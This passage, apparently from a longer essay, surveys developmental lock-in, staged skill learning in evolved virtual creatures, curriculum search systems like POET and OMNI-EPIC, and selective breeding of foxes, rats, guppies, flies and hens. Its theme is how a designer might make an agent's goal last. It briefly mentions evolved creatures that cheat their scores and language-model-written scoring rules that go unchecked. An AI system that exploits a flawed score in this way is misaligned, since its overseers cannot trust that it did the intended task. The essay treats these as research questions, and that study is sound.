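In the 1980s, many biologists saw lock-in as a restriction on evolution. *From developmental constraint to evolvability* describes how "developmental constraint" became a central idea for people who wanted to show that development mattered to evolution. Since then, more of them have asked how development helps lineages evolve.

In their 2005 book *The Plausibility of Life*, Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argue that the processes that hardly ever change make it easier for everything else to change. These "conserved core processes" include the ways cells signal to each other, move and divide, which are similar in very different animals.

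In a growing limb, for example, nerves extend outwards and survive where they connect to muscles, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. No fixed plan specifies where each muscle, nerve and blood vessel must go, so if a mutation makes a bone longer, the other tissues mostly adjust to it. A bat's ancestors could therefore evolve longer fingers without separate mutations to lengthen every nerve and blood vessel.

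In the multiplicative model, a core process that makes later stages adaptable raises $q$ for other changes. Raising $q$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a change to the first of 50 stages about a hundred times as likely to be harmless. But the core processes themselves become harder to change, because the rest of the body now relies on them.

Simon had made a related point with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, one has to put down his unfinished watch, which falls to pieces. The other builds his watches from stable groups of ten parts, so he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that if each has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a part, the first will take about four thousand times as long to finish a watch. Stable groups make it quicker to build something new, but they also limit the shapes the watchmaker can build.

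Kirschner and Gerhart's argument is compatible with entrenchment. The same signalling system can be nearly impossible to replace and still be the reason that limbs vary so easily. The reason core processes have lasted is less clear. They may have lasted because lineages that vary more easily tend to survive longer, or just because changing these processes is usually fatal, in which case the extra variety is a lucky side effect.

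### Lock-in as a way to steer

These biologists and philosophers were trying to explain evolution, not to advise anyone on steering it, so any lessons for a designer are inferences from their work. The most direct is that a feature is easiest to change before much depends on it. But the designer also knows the least at that point, and may not see that a feature matters until it is locked in. In Lenski's *E. coli*, the mutations that made citrate use possible gave almost no sign that they had done so. Xue and colleagues think that structures which open up many possibilities are often equally hard to notice when they first appear.

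Lock-in also preserves unwanted features as firmly as wanted ones, since it depends only on what would break if a feature were changed. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaners that head for dark patches evolve ways of mapping rooms and planning routes that rely on the location of dark patches. Removing the preference for dark patches would then damage these abilities, so it would be about as hard as removing a preference for dust that supported the same abilities.

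A designer who wants a goal to last could try to use the same effect by making useful abilities depend on the goal. Nothing else depended on the leading 1 in the bit strings, so it disappeared once nobody protected it. If the strings had needed it to copy themselves, selection would have preserved it without that protection.

However, dependence may preserve a mechanism without preserving its purpose. Xue and colleagues give the example of feathers, which first kept animals warm and later made flight possible. On Picbreeder, the connection that had controlled a keyhole later controlled a standing man. Likewise, if a designer locked in a circuit that made a robot pursue clean floors, the circuit might survive because the robot's navigation came to depend on it, even after it had stopped making the robot clean.

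Protecting a feature also makes it harder to correct. If a goal is kept separate from everything else, a designer can correct it easily, but further evolution can remove it just as easily. Both become harder when everything depends on the goal. This may be a good reason to delay entrenching a goal until the designer is confident it is the right one, although a search that keeps adding new stages may entrench it before then.

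The hourglass suggests that being early is not enough to fix a stage in place either. Some sea urchins have lost an early stage that their relatives still have, yet the adults remain much the same. A designer who gave an agent a goal at the start of its evolution could not assume that the goal would be the last thing to change. A better test would be to disable the part responsible for the goal in a copy of the agent and see how much else stops working.

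Designers do have some advantages over nature. They can keep a broken design while they repair its later stages, just as the thief can leave the lock shut for 90 trials, if they protect it from competitors that already work. They can also prevent changes to a stage once it is finished, which is how some experimenters have taught simulated creatures one skill after another.

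## Simulated creatures that learn in fixed stages

Researchers began to lock skills in virtual creatures because they wanted more complicated behaviour than earlier creatures had shown.

Karl Sims evolved the best-known virtual creatures in 1994. Each is a set of jointed blocks controlled by a small network, and its body and brain evolve together in a simulated physical world. Sims scored the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Separate runs often produced quite different bodies for the same task, including water snakes and creatures with flippers. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also shows outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

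### A syllabus of ten skills

For almost two decades, nobody evolved simulated creatures that clearly did more than follow a light. In *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) wanted to evolve one that would run up to a target and strike it, or run away if the target was dangerous. They thought a single score for all these behaviors was unlikely to work, so they wrote a syllabus of skills for the creature to learn in stages.

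| Skill | Earlier skills it uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Move forward | none |
| 2. Turn left | none |
| 3. Turn right | none |
| 4. Turn towards a light | 2 and 3 |
| 5. Move to a light | 1 and 4 |
| 6. Strike the ground | none |
| 7. Attack a light | 5 and 6 |
| 8. Turn away from a light | 2 and 3 |
| 9. Retreat from a light | 1 and 8 |
| 10. Choose between attack and retreat | 7 and 9 |

Each skill has its own score and its own run of evolution. When a creature has evolved the skill, the program locks the parts of the brain that produce it, so that mutations can no longer change them. It also adds a kind of volume control. Every signal $s_i$ that leaves the locked skill becomes

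$$s_i'=\sigma s_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the skill is off, and at 1 it runs at full strength. Later skills can adjust $\sigma$ as if the whole skill were a single muscle. To turn towards a light, for example, the creature only has to evolve a rule for when to turn left or right, because it already has the movements. Lessin and colleagues call this encapsulation.

Two skills may send conflicting signals, so the designer also lists which skills shouldn't run together. At any given moment, the program gives full control to the most active of these and silences the others.

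Once the creature has learned its first skill, its skeleton stops changing, because a change to a joint could ruin a way of walking that evolved for the old joint. The creature can still gain muscles and light sensors, which don't disturb the skills it already has.

One creature learned all ten skills in the syllabus. The first five roughly matched what Sims had achieved, so the full set roughly doubled the number of distinct behaviours. That comparison is with other people's creatures, and the researchers didn't report trying to evolve the same behaviour without the syllabus, so we can't tell how much each part of the method contributed. It is plausible that a single score would have failed, given that EQU never evolved in Avida without rewards for simpler functions.

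In *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method*, Lessin, Fussell and colleagues (2015) compared how creatures learned two skills. The creatures improved irregularly in five runs of learning to turn left, but quickly and consistently in five runs of learning to turn towards a light, which reuses the locked turns. Reuse may explain the difference, but the second task might also just be easier.

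The designers chose each skill but not how the creature would perform it. This one struck the ground by jumping up and down on it. They also had to be careful with the scores. For the last skill, they tested the creature in several directions, once with a harmless target and once with a dangerous one. With simpler scoring, creatures evolved that reacted to a light in a given position in the same way whichever target it was. The researchers therefore separated the better and the worse of the two results in each direction. If $f^+$ is the average of the better results, $f^-$ is the average of the worse ones, and $n$ is the number of directions, the score is

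$$\frac{f^+ + 2n f^-}{2n+1}.$$

Suppose there are four directions and a creature always attacks, scoring 1 with harmless targets and 0 with dangerous ones. This formula gives it 1/9, or about 0.11, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. A creature that tells the targets apart can still score 1.

So a designer who uses a syllabus still has to choose good scores, and has ten to get right instead of one, though each covers less and is easier to check by watching the creature. People could also pick among the high scorers at the end of each stage, which would give them another chance to catch tricks like the ones Krcah found in the "jumping" creatures.

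### The cost of freezing the skeleton

A joint that works well for walking forward and turning left may make it impossible to turn right. If the skeleton is already frozen, more evolution won't help. In a 2014 follow-up, *Adapting Morphology to Multiple Tasks in Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen instead let the skeleton keep changing and retested the old skills.

This version adds each new skill in two steps. First, the body and the new skill evolve together, and any creature whose old skills get much worse scores zero. Then the body stays fixed while each old skill has some generations to adjust to it. This is like resetting the later wheels of the developmental lock after turning an earlier one, except that here the program repairs old skills to suit a new one.

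To compare the two versions, the researchers took creatures that could already walk and evolved them to reach as high as possible. The 2015 paper gives the scores.

| Creature | Best score with a frozen skeleton | Scores when the skeleton could change |
|---|---|---|
| Snake-like | 0.174 | 0.267 |
| Four-legged | 0.164 | 0.209, 0.294 and 0.314 |

The snake-like creature reached higher by growing another segment. The best four-legged creature grew a pair of tall limbs just for reaching, and scored nearly twice as much as any four-legged creature with the old skeleton. A third kind of creature evolved only two ways to reach while its skeleton was fixed, jumping and tipping over. When its skeleton could change, it also evolved telescoping limbs and a sort of push-up.

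Lessin and colleagues designed this task to show the benefits of a changing body, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks. But the result shows that freezing a stage can limit skills nobody was considering at the time, because a skeleton that was good enough for walking turned out to be poor for reaching.

Keeping the skeleton flexible has drawbacks too. If each skill needs one test, and every new skill means retesting all the old ones, ten skills take $1+2+\dots+10=55$ tests instead of ten. But only four of the ten skills control the body directly, and if the creatures learn those first and the skeleton is then frozen, the total falls to 16. The creatures also only had to keep their old skills above a set level, so they could get somewhat worse at walking. The more skills that depend directly on the body, the more likely it is that a change that helps one will harm another. Lessin and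 colleagues think this conflict between skills is harder to overcome than the extra testing.

### Robots with a shortened childhood

A designer can also make an early stage temporary. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots to a light 20 metres away. At first, each robot started as a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a network had evolved that could reach the light, Bongard made the legs finish growing two-thirds of the way through each robot's life, then one-third of the way through, and finally gave the robots full-grown legs from birth. After each change, evolution continued until a robot could reach the light again.

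Bongard ran 5,000 trials, 100 for each combination of body (four-legged or six-legged), light position (five) and version of the procedure (five). For every light position, six-legged robots that went through the shrinking childhood evolved successful behaviour faster than those that always had adult bodies. For four-legged robots, the difference was significant only for the hardest position, 45 degrees to the left. The networks that evolved this way also coped better when Bongard disturbed the robots with small random forces.

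In another version of the experiment, early generations had eel-like bodies and later ones had legs, but no robot's body changed during its life. These robots took longer than the ones that had adult bodies throughout, which suggests that starting with an easier body does not alone explain the earlier benefit. Each time the body changed, networks that had evolved for the previous body had to control a new one. In the successful version, every network had already controlled an adult body for at least a moment at the end of the robot's life. The other schedules Bongard tried worked well only if the adult body appeared in the first phase.

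This suggests that a syllabus needs more than easy early stages. Those stages may also need to include some of the conditions the agent will face later.

Bongard never locked the networks, but the first stage still affected how later robots moved. The eel-like robots had to push themselves along with their spines, and their legged descendants kept doing so even after he removed the eel-like stage from their lives. In one typical trial, some of the final robot's six legs didn't move at all.

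### How learned abilities become inherited

Bongard himself decided when to shorten his simulated creatures' childhood. Evolution can also turn a trait that animals acquire during their lives into one they are born with. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Animals born closer to the right behavior learn it sooner and leave more offspring, although what they learn does not change their genes.

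*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a very simple model of this. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. The gene can make the connection present, make it absent, or leave it to be set by learning. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible networks is useful, and the others are all equally bad. Evolution without learning therefore has nothing to guide it, and it never found the useful network.

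Learning in the model is just guessing. Each organism tries random settings for its undecided connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the right network. The sooner it does, the more offspring it tends to have. If all its fixed connections are correct and $k$ are undecided, each guess has a probability of $2^{-k}$ of being right. The chance of success within 1,000 guesses is

$$1-\left(1-2^{-k}\right)^{1000}.$$

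With 13 undecided connections this is about 11%, with ten it is about 62%, and with five it is practically certain. An organism with half the right genes therefore has an advantage over one with a third of them, although neither was born with a working network. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Learning has the same effect as the rewards for simpler functions in Avida, but nobody has to choose the intermediate steps.

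The last few connections tend to stay undecided. An organism with three of them needs only eight guesses on average, so fixing them genetically would barely shorten its learning. Evolution makes a learned ability inherited only to the extent that having to learn it hurts an organism's chances of surviving or reproducing. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* applies this reasoning to walking, since an animal that can't learn to walk early in life may die. It reports a strong Baldwin effect in the body shapes of simulated creatures.

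Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem with no gradual path to the answer, and they say the effect matters little where evolution can already improve in small steps. They also assume the organism can recognise the right network when it finds it. In a footnote, they point out that this ability must come first, and that some traits now inherited may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors pursued. This is relevant to steering because it suggests an agent's goals could influence what evolution later fixes in its descendants. But we can't learn from the model where such goals come from, since Hinton and Nowlan built in the only one it has.

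### What evolution chose to fix

Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2018), in *How morphological development can guide evolution*, looked for a similar effect in soft robots made of 48 small cubes that expanded and contracted rhythmically. The genes set each cube's resting size and the timing of its rhythm, and a robot's score was the distance it travelled in ten seconds. In half the runs, a robot kept the same body and timing all its life. In the other half, the genes set starting and final values for each cube, and the robot changed steadily from one to the other.

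| | Fixed for life | Changing during life |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 30 |
| Typical final speed, body lengths per second | 1 | over 5 |
| Runs that found the fast design | 6 | 25 |

The fast design rolls instead of walking. A robot that falls over early in its life can no longer walk, so evolution without development usually eliminates robots that are close to rolling. A robot whose body changes as it ages can walk for most of its life and tumble forward at the very end, gaining an extra body length. Its descendants rolled earlier and earlier in their lives, until they rolled from birth.

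By that time the robots' bodies hardly changed during their lives. When the researchers removed the remaining development, the robots lost very little speed, so development had helped evolution find the design but the finished robots didn't need it. But the timing of the cubes never became fixed. Kriegman and colleagues think this is because a good rolling body works with almost any timing. Fast robots kept most of their ability after 1,000 random changes to their timing, while a single change usually stopped the robots that had evolved without development.

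The researchers conclude that evolution fixes the traits that make an organism tolerant of changes in its other traits. This resembles Kirschner and Gerhart's argument about conserved core processes, and it could help a designer decide what to lock. Lessin and colleagues locked skeletons because the skeletons came first. These results suggest instead looking for the parts that, once locked, leave everything else the most freedom to change.

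The benefit isn't general, though. When Kriegman and colleagues repeated the experiment with rigid robots and neural networks, some traits again became fixed and others didn't, but this did not always help evolution. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* mentions another study from the same group, in which soft robots changed their stiffness in response to their surroundings but did not evolve any better.

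The rolling robots also show that a designer who lets evolution choose the stages gives up some control over the result. No designer would have planned a stage in which the robot falls over at the end of a walk. That stage led to a much faster robot, but not to one that would satisfy a designer who wanted it to walk.

### Letting the search set the tasks

In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, in which the tasks evolve too. POET starts with a two-legged walker on nearly flat ground. As it trains the walker, it periodically makes altered copies of the course with higher stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground. It keeps only new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, favoring those unlike earlier courses. It also regularly tests each walker on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

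In one case, a walker on flat ground settled into moving on one knee. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, the upright walker did better there than the kneeling one, which had nearly stopped improving. The syllabus of Lessin and colleagues would have locked forward movement as the first skill, so the walker would have kept moving on one knee.

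Wang and colleagues tested whether these detours mattered by trying to solve difficult courses that POET had solved, but without them. Walkers that trained on such a course from the start often learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost points for falling. The researchers then built a curriculum for each course. A new walker started on easy ground, and whenever it did well enough, the course became a little more like the target. With a similar amount of computation, this worked for some of the less difficult targets but fell well short on the hardest ones. POET also failed to solve the hardest kind of course when walkers could not move between courses.

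This experiment is better evidence than the Picbreeder comparison, because the same kind of walker learned in the same way with and without a target. But the targets were all courses that POET had already solved, which gave POET an advantage. The curriculum also made the courses harder automatically, with no expert to notice that a walker was kneeling and send it back, so the experiment doesn't show that a good teacher would fail. As with Picbreeder, nobody could have chosen a particular result in advance and expected POET to produce it.

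*Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* reports a similar advantage in a much simpler system, where the agents are moving patterns on a grid. A search that sets its own intermediate targets found 91 stable patterns that moved faster than a set speed among obstacles, while random search and a hand-made search found none.

POET can only vary a few features of an obstacle course. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune presented in 2025, uses language models to create a wider range of tasks. One model uses an archive of tasks that simulated robots have already learned or failed to describe a new one that should be interesting and not too hard. Another writes the program for the task, including its scoring rule. A further check for interest rejects tasks too similar to earlier ones. A robot then trains on the task, and the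 result goes into the archive for use in proposing the next task. Without the archive or the check for interest, the tasks were less varied.

This gives the designer a new way to steer, by describing in plain language what kinds of task they want, but it also gives the model a lot of control. In Lessin's syllabus, people wrote all ten scores and watched the creatures that resulted. When a model writes both the task and the scoring rule, a bad score like the ones in Avida's sister experiments can enter the sequence without anyone reading it, and later tasks may build on what the robot learned from it.

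### Skills without goals

A designer who writes a syllabus and locks each stage can choose which skills a creature has, the order in which it gets them, and what later skills can build on. This is more control than anyone had over Tierra or Picbreeder. But all of these experiments measured only whether an agent could do a task, not what it was trying to do or whether it would keep pursuing that goal once something else was rewarded more.

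A designer might not be able to lock in a goal the way Lessin and colleagues locked in walking, as their own creature suggests. Its locked skill of moving forward takes it towards the light when it attacks and away from the light when it retreats. The lock guarantees that the skill will still work, but later parts of the brain control when it is used and can switch it off by setting $\sigma$ to 0. They could control or switch off a locked goal in the same way.

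The designer could instead lock the part that makes the final choice, which in this creature is between attack and retreat, but that part would no longer make the final choice once evolution added a layer above it. Lessin and colleagues suggest that the next skill could be getting up after a fall, with a new part to choose between that and everything the creature did before. An open-ended search would keep adding such layers, and each could overrule the one below.

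One way to test this would be to lock in a preference, such as for one colour of light over another, and then evolve further skills that score higher when the creature ignores that preference. The experimenter could count how many layers of skills it takes before the preference no longer affects where the creature goes.

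## Breeding animals for temperament and ability

People have steered the evolution of minds for thousands of years by choosing which animals may breed. Dogs descend from wolves, but many of them will herd sheep, guard a house or miss their owner. Ecoffet and colleagues take dogs as evidence that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced, even if they did not direct that process. Breeders have also changed what animals want as well as what they can do, which nobody did with the simulated creatures.

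### How much one generation can change

The basic rule for predicting the result of selection is the breeder's equation:

$$R=h^2S.$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents' average is above the whole population's average, and $R$ is how far their offspring's average is above that same population average. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, so parents reliably pass them on.

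Suppose dogs average 50 on a test of friendliness, and a breeder breeds only from a group that averages 60. The parents are 10 points above the mean. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation gains $0.3\times10=3$ points and averages 53. The parents' other seven points came from things they don't pass on, such as a good upbringing or a good day at the test.

If the breeder can keep finding parents 10 points above the current average, and heritability doesn't change, the gain after ten generations is 30 points. But selection tends to use up the genetic variation it depends on. If all the animals carry the same relevant genes, heritability is zero and selecting parents produces no further gain.

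Selection on one trait often changes others too, which is called a correlated response. It happens when the same genes affect both traits, or when the genes for each are close together on a chromosome and usually pass to offspring together. If a breeder selects for trait $X$, the expected change in trait $Y$ is

$$R_Y=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_A(X,Y)}{V_A(X)}\,R_X.$$

The fraction is the average change in the heritable part of $Y$ for each one-point change in the heritable part of $X$. If genes that add a point of friendliness also tend to remove half a point of alertness, a breeder who gains three points of friendliness loses one and a half points of alertness, perhaps without measuring the loss.

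### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness. He thought that ancient people had selected animals mainly for tameness, and that floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats appeared as side effects of that selection. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, describes how it worked in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

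The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food and tried to stroke it. The team tested pups both in a cage and in an enclosure with other pups, where they could approach either the person or each other. The second test is unusual among the cases so far because it measures a preference and not just a skill.

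The team selected the foxes for tameness alone. In later years it let only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. It didn't train the foxes, and it kept their contact with people short, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect their genes.

In the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The team added a new category for them, the "domesticated elite". The table combines Trut's 1999 figures with those in Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017).

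| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |
| 58 | about 70% |

This was fast, but slower than the breeder's equation suggests. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females about 1.40, so $S$ is about 1.73. Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defend themselves against an experimenter. If that is the heritability, the average should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Raising the elite share from 2% to 75% requires a rise of about 2.7 standard deviations, which should have taken four or five generations but took at least 24.

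There are several possible reasons. The 35% may include genetic effects that parents don't reliably pass on, and selection may have used up some of the variation. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, and these foxes would have pulled the average back. The share of elites has also not risen since the 1990s. Trut writes that the foxes have become even friendlier, so the category may now be too broad to show further change.

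Much of the change was clearly genetic. Trut also had a line of foxes bred for aggression, and she transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, the tame pups ran to greet people while their aggressive foster mother growled and threw them back into the nest.

Physiological measurements suggest that the tame foxes became less afraid of people, rather than approaching them despite their fear. After 12 generations, their resting levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 they had halved again. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) describes a separate comparison in which foxes from a line selected for tameness had less of the stress hormone cortisol than ordinary Finnish farm foxes, both before and after people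 caught and restrained them. Hybrids were in between. The groups were small, with fewer than 20 foxes each. Agencia SINC's *Los zorros amigables muestran cambios en la región cerebral* reports that researchers at Cornell University also found fewer neurons linked to aggression in the friendly foxes.

Part of the change was in when fear begins. Ordinary fox pups start to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, while the tame ones start at nine weeks or later, which gives them longer to get used to people. The team had selected for behaviour, and this delayed an early stage of development that could shift without harming the rest of the fox.

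### Were they wild, and did the floppy ears come with tameness?

Trut wrote in 1999 that the foxes Belyaev started with were already tamer than wild foxes. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them further back, to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Popular accounts often omit this history and say that Belyaev turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations.

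Farmers there had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Many foxes would not mate in captivity, and females often ate their young, so the ones that left descendants were probably calmer than average. A photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. Researchers checked the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment and found that all of them descended from Canadian foxes.

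Belyaev was therefore mostly selecting among differences that already existed. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (2015), a genetic study of the foxes, draws the same conclusion from how quickly they changed in the first ten generations. This also means we can't use the experiment to estimate how long it takes to tame a wild fox. *Fear and Foxes* (2020) adds that if the founders were already partly tame, the aggressive line may show how quickly breeding can undo tameness.

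Lord and colleagues also questioned the "domestication syndrome", the set of traits that Belyaev expected as side effects. They found these figures for four of the traits.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White patches and floppy ears had already appeared in foxes on Prince Edward Island, where breeders deliberately selected for unusual coats. Both Russian populations were small enough for chance to make a trait common in one and rare in the other. The people choosing the parents could also see the foxes' coats and tails, and may have unknowingly favoured the doglike ones. If the same genes cause tameness and these traits, the tamer foxes within the selected line should be more likely to have the traits, but nobody had shown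 that they were.

White patches appeared in 12% of one group of foxes and 1% of the other. The foxes in each group share ancestors, so even with hundreds of foxes, this is closer to a single comparison between two populations. That makes chance harder to rule out than the size of the difference suggests. Lenski had twelve populations of bacteria, so he could see which changes recurred. A convincing test with foxes would need several separate lines bred for tameness.

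In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues accepted some of the points about the foxes' origin but replied that Lord's criteria were too strict. They argued that nearly all domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour, whatever the cause. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, and Trut's group also objected. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of these comparisons use the wrong wild animal. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses.

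*The domestication of the larynx* (2024) defends Belyaev's idea and cites a successful repeat with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness also changed other behaviour and brain chemistry. Lord and colleagues note that those rats had been living close to people. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* (2025) reports that selection also changed an unselected trait in the ancestor of the chicken. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) gives a rival explanation in its title.

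There is good evidence that selecting for tameness also changes other traits, such as stress hormones and the timing of fear. The evidence that it produces a standard set of visible side effects is much weaker. Someone selecting for a temperament should expect side effects, but can't assume they will match those seen in another species.

### Bright rats and dull rats

Temperament is fairly easy to see in an animal's behaviour, but ability is harder to select for because an animal can do well on a test for many reasons.

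Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began breeding rats for maze learning in the 1920s. He described the results in *Genetic Differences in Maze-Learning Ability in Rats* (1940). He started with 142 rats and counted how often each one entered a blind alley on its way to food. He then bred the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and did the same with the rats that made the most. By about the seventh generation the two lines hardly overlapped, and further selection did little to widen the gap.

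Tryon's "maze-bright" rats did better than his "maze-dull" rats in his maze but had no consistent advantage elsewhere, although the names make it sound as if he had bred for intelligence. Searle (1949) found this in *The Organization of Hereditary Maze-Brightness and Maze-Dullness* by comparing the lines on 30 measures from several mazes and other tests. The dull rats did as well or better on some tests, including ones where the reward was getting out of water.

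Searle concluded that the lines differed mainly in motivation and emotion. The bright rats were more motivated by food and less by escape from water, and the maze's mechanical parts seemed to frighten the dull rats. Tryon's error count couldn't distinguish a rat that learned well from one that was hungry and unafraid of the doors, just as the dirt score couldn't distinguish the two robot vacuum controllers.

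This result is useful to anyone who wants to select minds by their test scores. Tryon meant to select for an ability, but to a large extent he selected for what the rats wanted and feared. He had no reason to notice, because the score he was tracking kept improving.

Even on a single kind of test, the advantage of animals bred to be bright can depend on how they grow up. Cooper and Zubek (1958) showed this in *Effects of Enriched and Restricted Early Environments on the Learning Ability of Bright and Dull Rats*, using different rats, bred at McGill University.

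| Early environment | Average errors, bright line | Average errors, dull line |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cages | 170 | 170 |
| Ordinary laboratory cages | 117 | 164 |
| Cages with ramps, tunnels and other objects | 111 | 120 |

The breeders had selected among animals kept in ordinary cages, and the difference was large only in such cages. Genes still mattered, but their effects depended on conditions that the breeders had kept constant.

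### What larger brains and better learning cost

Another approach is to select for brain anatomy instead of performance. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for brain size in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain*. They couldn't weigh a brain without killing the fish, so they let pairs breed first and weighed the parents' brains afterwards. They then bred one set of lines from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains relative to body size, and another from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest.

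After only two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9% between the two sets. Females from the large-brained lines were better at learning which number of symbols marked the location of food, but males showed no clear advantage. Guts were about 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females, and the females also had about 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

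One learning test can't show that the fish were cleverer in general, for the same reason that Tryon's maze couldn't show this for rats. The drawbacks are easier to interpret. Brains use a lot of energy, so a fish with a larger brain has less left for its gut and its young. Outside the laboratory, selection would act on all of these traits together, whereas the breeder selected only for brain size.

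Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki got a similar result in fruit flies, but they did it by designing the flies' environment. In *Experimental Evolution of Learning Ability in Fruit Flies* (2002), they offered flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies without quinine. They kept only the eggs the flies then laid on the jelly that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter left more offspring. They also switched the bitter fruit between generations, because otherwise an inborn dislike of one fruit would have worked as well as learning.

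From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were noticeably better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter. They learned faster and remembered for longer, and the improvement carried over to flavours new to the experiment. This is better evidence of a general ability than Tryon had, although all the tests involved avoiding an unpleasant taste.

In a 2003 follow-up, *A Fitness Cost of Learning Ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from the improved lines competed less well when food was short. This helps explain why ordinary flies don't already learn better, even though they have the genetic variation to do so. It also suggests that the improvement would fade if the flies returned to conditions where learning helped less and food was scarce. Breeders may therefore have to keep selecting for a trait to maintain it when natural selection works against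 it.

### Choosing the cage instead of the hen

So far the breeders have chosen individuals, or the offspring of particular pairs. Choosing this way can go wrong when animals affect each other. A hen may lay more eggs than her cagemates because she is healthy, or because she bullies them away from the food.

Suppose a bully in a cage of nine lays 10 more eggs a year than she otherwise would, but costs each of the other eight hens 5 eggs. A farmer who breeds the best layers will choose her. Her effect on the cage as a whole is

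$$10-8\times5=-30,$$

so a farmer who breeds from the best cages will reject her. Selecting individuals can therefore make the total worse while every chosen parent looks excellent.

*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) describes how William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, caged each rooster's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a group. He didn't trim their beaks, which farmers commonly do to stop hens from injuring each other.

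| | Second generation | Third generation or later |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Eggs per hen at the start of the year | 91 | 237 |

By the fourth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone. Muir thought this selection might make beak trimming unnecessary.

Mortality fell so far in a single generation that something besides selection may have helped, such as a better year for the flock. The unselected hens lived in single cages, so we can't use them to judge how much conditions in shared cages had changed between those years. But Craig and Muir later put selected, unselected and commercial hens in shared cages at the same time, and the selected hens suffered much less from pecking. The commercial strain, whose breeders had concentrated on individual performance, did worst.

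Keeping families together was also important. If nine unrelated hens share a cage, good and bad genes mostly average out, and only a ninth of the genetic variation is between cages. For half-sisters, who share a quarter of the relevant variation, the fraction is

$$\frac{1+8\times0.25}{9}=\frac13.$$

That gives the breeder three times as much variation between cages to select on. It also means a gentle hen's cagemates tend to carry the same genes for gentleness, so part of the benefit of her behavior goes to hens who will pass those genes on.

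A breeder who wants animals to cooperate should therefore score the whole group whose welfare matters, not just its best member. But a group's score doesn't count harm to other groups. If hens in one cage could steal food from the next, selecting the most productive cages could favour hens that steal. Muir's cages kept the groups apart, and his method might not have worked as well in an open barn.

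### Bees that got away

In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybee queens to Brazil. European bees produced little honey in the tropics, and he hoped to breed a strain that did better. The African bees defended their nests much more fiercely, a trait he intended to breed out. The following year, 26 colonies escaped after someone removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives.

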